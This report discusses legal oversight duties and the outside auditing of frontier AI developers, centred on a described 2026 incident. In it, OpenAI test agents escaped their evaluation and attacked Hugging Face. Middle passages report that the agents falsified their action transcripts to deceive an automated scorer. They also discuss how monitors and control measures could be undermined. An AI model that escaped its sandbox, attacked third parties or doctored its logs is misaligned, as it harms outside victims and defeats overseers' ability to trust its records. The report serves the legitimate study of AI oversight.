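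The attorneys general of California and Delaware have both investigated OpenAI since the attack. The subpoena that preceded California's lawsuit covered cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena, a year after it approved the restructuring. No findings from Delaware's inquiry are publicly known. The inquiry matters for oversight because a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the attorney general is usually the one who can hold them accountable for neglecting its mission.

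### What Delaware law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors have. The duty to oversee a company is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare business that had paid about $250 million after allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company obeys the law.

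Directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they consciously ignore its warnings. Carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and for two decades courts dismissed most of these claims at an early stage.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim could get past that stage. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had safety manuals and government inspections, and its managers had received worrying test results for years. But the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule that managers must report problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim continue because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold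 only ice cream, and the managers' safety work did not excuse the directors' failure to set up a way to hear about it.

Two years later a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. The shareholders said that after the first crash, directors treated the aircraft mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

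That money went to Boeing because shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf against its directors. A working oversight system therefore protects the directors, but it does not give the company a defence against claims from anyone else. Blue Bell itself pleaded guilty to shipping contaminated food and paid millions in penalties, and families of the crash victims sued Boeing regardless of what its board had known. A frontier developer could have an excellent board committee and still owe Hugging Face the full cost of an attack.

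Model safety is probably as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. Delaware courts also enforce the oversight duty more readily when a company breaks the law than when it takes a bad business risk. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a board that never asks whether staff do so is ignoring a legal duty. That makes a claim against its members easier to bring.

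The directors' liability for the events at OpenAI would depend heavily on the board's minutes. If no procedure required staff to tell the for-profit's directors about agents escaping their tests, shareholders would compare the board with Blue Bell's. If the directors heard about the escapes and deliberately did nothing, they would be exposed to liability for ignoring a warning. If they heard, asked for better isolation and were told it was in place, they would probably be safe from liability, even though the attack still happened.

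In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must also watch for serious problems within their own area of work and report them upwards. A developer's head of safety who noticed a dangerous pattern and deliberately kept it from the board could therefore be personally liable. This gives safety executives a reason to speak up, but no power over the person they report to.

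### The case for using insiders

The strongest reason to rely on insiders is that they can read raw logs, unreleased research and colleagues' messages about a failed test. Developers hesitate to show this material to outsiders because a leak could expose model weights or instructions for dangerous attacks. Gomez and colleagues add that permanent staff learn how a company really works and can check months later whether it made the fixes it promised.

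Insiders also act faster. An engineer on duty can stop an escaping agent within minutes, while a part-time committee may need days to meet. Few people outside the leading companies have worked on the most advanced models, so even a committee of respected outsiders could focus on the wrong test.

The June warning at OpenAI is the strongest objection to these arguments. The staff who examined the suspicious activity had access, were there at the time and presumably understood the systems, yet they advised that the evaluation could continue. This may have been an honest mistake, and an independent reviewer might have made it too. But the case shows that knowledge doesn't guarantee a good decision, and it gives little support for leaving that decision to people whose colleagues want the work to continue.

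Italian supervisory bodies may include employees, provided they are not subordinate to the people they supervise. Impregilo's compliance officer was. A frontier developer could likewise keep its experts in-house but take control over their jobs away from executives. A small audit team could work in the company's offices with permanent read-only access to test logs, while a board committee with no executives on it hired the team's head and set the team's budget and pay. Team members would not receive shares whose value depended on the next launch.

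The committee could then let any on-duty engineer stop a dangerous test immediately, because speed matters there, but require management to get the committee's approval before restarting, because that decision needs the directors' independence. At OpenAI, the staff who connected the agents to the evaluation on 27 June would then have sent their finding to the committee's auditors as well as to the team running the tests.

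## What outside auditors add and what limits them

Even a well-protected internal audit team works for the developer, and customers, insurers and courts cannot see the records it reviews. An outside auditor can read confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can use, as financial auditors do with company accounts. The practice is so new in frontier AI that developers negotiate each reviewer's access separately and often control what the reviewer may publish.

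### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. A developer could pass the first check and fail the second if, for example, it truthfully said that it tests its agents once a year but its framework requires monthly tests.

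The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The social harms fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, because testing a model alone can mislead. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The problem arose during development, so testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught it. Much also depends on procedures, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place it runs a model.

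Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about one system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
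| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Conclusions about risk across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | Greater confidence in those conclusions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to expose deliberate deception | The auditor can rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

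Suppose a developer claims that its test agents cannot reach the internet. At the first level, an auditor might attack a test environment the company set up for the audit and take the company's word that its other environments are the same. At the second level, the auditor would also interview engineers and read the network settings and incident records. To reach the fourth level, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had prepared a secure environment for the audit and ran its real tests somewhere else.

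The access an auditor needs grows with the level. It can include the model's internals, training records, figures on the company's computer use, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a developer could show the most sensitive documents to only a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

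Even basic checks can fail for lack of time or access. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the cyber safeguards of its GPT-5.5 model and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

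An accurate audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and filters. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Like Gomez and colleagues, they would combine periodic governance reviews with extra reviews after incidents. They would also monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

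The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work, and of Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations stand to gain if demand for audits grows.

### What the law asks of auditors and developers

SB 813 is mainly meant to identify competent auditors and has little effect on lawsuits. California will designate these auditors as independent verification organisations. When the state's Government Operations Agency writes the criteria, it must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and does not depend on the company it assesses for operations or management. According to GovBuddy's copy of the act, a designated auditor may charge that company a reasonable market rate but may not agree to a fee that depends on the result.

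The fee rule prevents the most direct kind of pressure, but a developer can still hire a different auditor next year. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, a harsh first report puts $8 million of future income at risk, even though the fee for that report is fixed.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misrepresentations in an audit report, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Cybersecurity matters because an auditor's files could contain a developer's most valuable secrets.

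SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated auditor. A developer that hires one can keep an unfavorable audit report private unless a court or another law requires disclosure. The auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings about each client. If it redacts part of this annual report, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

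AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, takes a lighter approach. Its 2025 text would require AI auditors to enrol in a public registry before carrying out certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. The registry would make auditors easier to find, but enrolling mainly involves supplying information, so enrolment would be weaker evidence of an auditor's competence than designation under SB 813.

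Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside audits. From 2028, SB 315 requires large developers to pay for one every year. It also requires them to follow their published frameworks, so any breach an auditor finds may violate the statute. California's SB 53 also makes such a breach illegal, but the state doesn't require an outside audit to check for one.

| Arrangement | Must a developer have an audit? | Possible result of a bad audit |
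|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | No penalty under the act, though either side can use the audit in a lawsuit |
| AB 1405 (California bill) | No, because it regulates auditors | No penalty under the bill for the developer |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year from 2028 | Evidence that the developer broke its legal duty to follow its framework |
| White House accord | Signatories agreed to one, but the accord is voluntary | No legal penalty under the accord |

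### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This could be a sensible system if staff run the controls, the auditor checks them, and the committee acts on the auditor's findings. But no court can enforce the accord, so its main legal effect may be indirect. A company that falsely claimed to be keeping its promises could face a lawsuit for deceiving the public.

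OpenAI has since cited the accord as one reason for letting four outside organisations assess its models. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company wrote that it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised more on 12 September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company's November announcement mentions the accord but not Altman's pledge, and suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge. He still welcomes the assessments because OpenAI allowed them voluntarily and chose credible organisations.

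### What METR saw after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had let outsiders into its offices once before, after the July attack. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they were allowed to do.

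OpenAI gave the outside auditors more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning while it was still conducting its own investigation of the attack. Its staff also answered the auditors' questions and collected data for them. This was unusually generous access for outsiders. METR took no payment.

The review focused on how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, or OpenAI's planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report on the attack before publication, so they could not vouch for it. Their work explains much about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but much less about whether managers should have stopped the tests in June, which is what an auditor of OpenAI's safety framework would want to know.

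The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, agents had succeeded in places, making it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the observed falsification was small in scale, but it means that an honest company could unknowingly give an auditor a false record.

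The amount of material was another difficulty, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly three years of full-time work to review them. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

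OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except a general description of its scope and terms, but the researchers could tell readers if it had removed something important and the two sides could not agree how to describe it. The researchers stated that, except where the text notes otherwise, no redaction affected their conclusions. Such disclosure is an easy and useful safeguard, because readers at least learn when something important is missing. The researchers also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone, and readers cannot detect a softened emphasis as easily as a redaction.

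According to The Decoder, METR has since said that in a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also see how a model behaves when trained without parts of that data, which could help show what caused the problem. All of this would take more than six days.

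### OpenAI's pilot with four assessors

OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Embedded assessors work inside a developer and use its systems. Each of the four organisations involved has a different task, according to their announcements and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Organisation | What it is to examine | Published arrangements |
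|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour | Free to choose what to investigate in the first assessment; the scope of the second was still under discussion in November |
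| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of alignment after training are good enough | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

The access is deeper than most outside testers have had. It includes unreleased models and, for Apollo, selected training data and versions of a model saved during training. Transluce's staff will also see models' raw reasoning, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's assessment is also narrower than the one it had proposed.

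OpenAI keeps a lot of control over the evidence. It can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the agreed access. It must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. Some of this is reasonable, since a careless or dishonest assessor could leak a model's weights. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo simply because it is unfavourable, but an assessor who has not seen a document cannot easily dispute the reason given for withholding it.

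Assessors' access to staff is also limited. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though OpenAI says the assessors may ask to speak to others. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to report her manager in confidence would therefore have a good reason not to approach them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, where they might find problems that nobody thought to mention.

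Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that the evidence had a gap, but might not learn that the monitoring system had been switched off.

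Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face involved one such model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests were missing dangerous behaviour in a model like that, the public would not learn of it from the report.

Transluce will send its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. This may be the pilot's most useful feature, because it gives the committee evidence that management has not summarised. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.

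Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. That right protects readers from mistaking a narrow result for a broad one, but it does not give Apollo the missing access. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access might leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Even if Apollo finds no sabotage in the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to show it, sabotage could still have happened in others.

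Another limit is that the pilot's assessors are studying how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them, whereas a court would ask whether managers followed the safety framework. None of the assessors has announced a full check of that. The closest is Transluce, which expects to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

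Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, which can make audits unreliable. Large factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, had to hire outside firms to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' figures with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did.

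The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would probably not have fixed Gujarat's audits, because a factory could still punish an honest auditor by hiring another. Random assignment removes that threat. The experiment tested several changes together, so their separate effects are unknown, but the central change was to have auditors chosen and paid independently of the factories. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms that would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient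 auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits.

Frontier AI would be a harder case. If only four organisations are qualified, a developer knows all of them and may have worked with each. A four-month study of a model is also much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement. A second auditor could still repeat a few tests from each audit, chosen after the first auditor had finished. SB 813 does not require repeat checks.

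METR refused payment in August and Transluce is refusing it now, which removes the conflict of interest that fees create. But both organisations want to study unreleased models, and OpenAI decides whom to invite back, so an assessor that criticises the company harshly might lose access it could not get elsewhere. A legal right of access, like a financial auditor's right to see the accounts, would reduce this dependence more than a rule about fees would.

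Auditors are in short supply partly because each audit takes so much work. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on one question at one company, which is 24 person-months of work. Studying the same question once a year at twelve developers would take 24 people working full time. A full audit would need more people, with skills in cybersecurity and governance as well as AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their staff, and that a new programme accredit auditors. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. That would protect auditors' independence but shrink the pool further, since developers employ many of the people with the right skills.

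Standards are also at an early stage. OpenAI told NPR that none exist yet for embedded assessments (story carried by Boise State Public Radio). In September it published its own principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if publishing a flaw would help attackers. Security researchers commonly give a company a fixed deadline, often 90 days, so that it cannot postpone publication indefinitely.

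Transluce will describe the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard will make it easier to compare assessors' access, but it does not specify how safe a model has to be. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so losing a client would no longer be the only penalty auditors had to fear.

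Even good auditors need someone to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. None of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot has announced any power to stop a test or a release. They can warn the company and, within the limits of their agreements, the public, but OpenAI's managers and its Safety and Security Committee decide whether to proceed.
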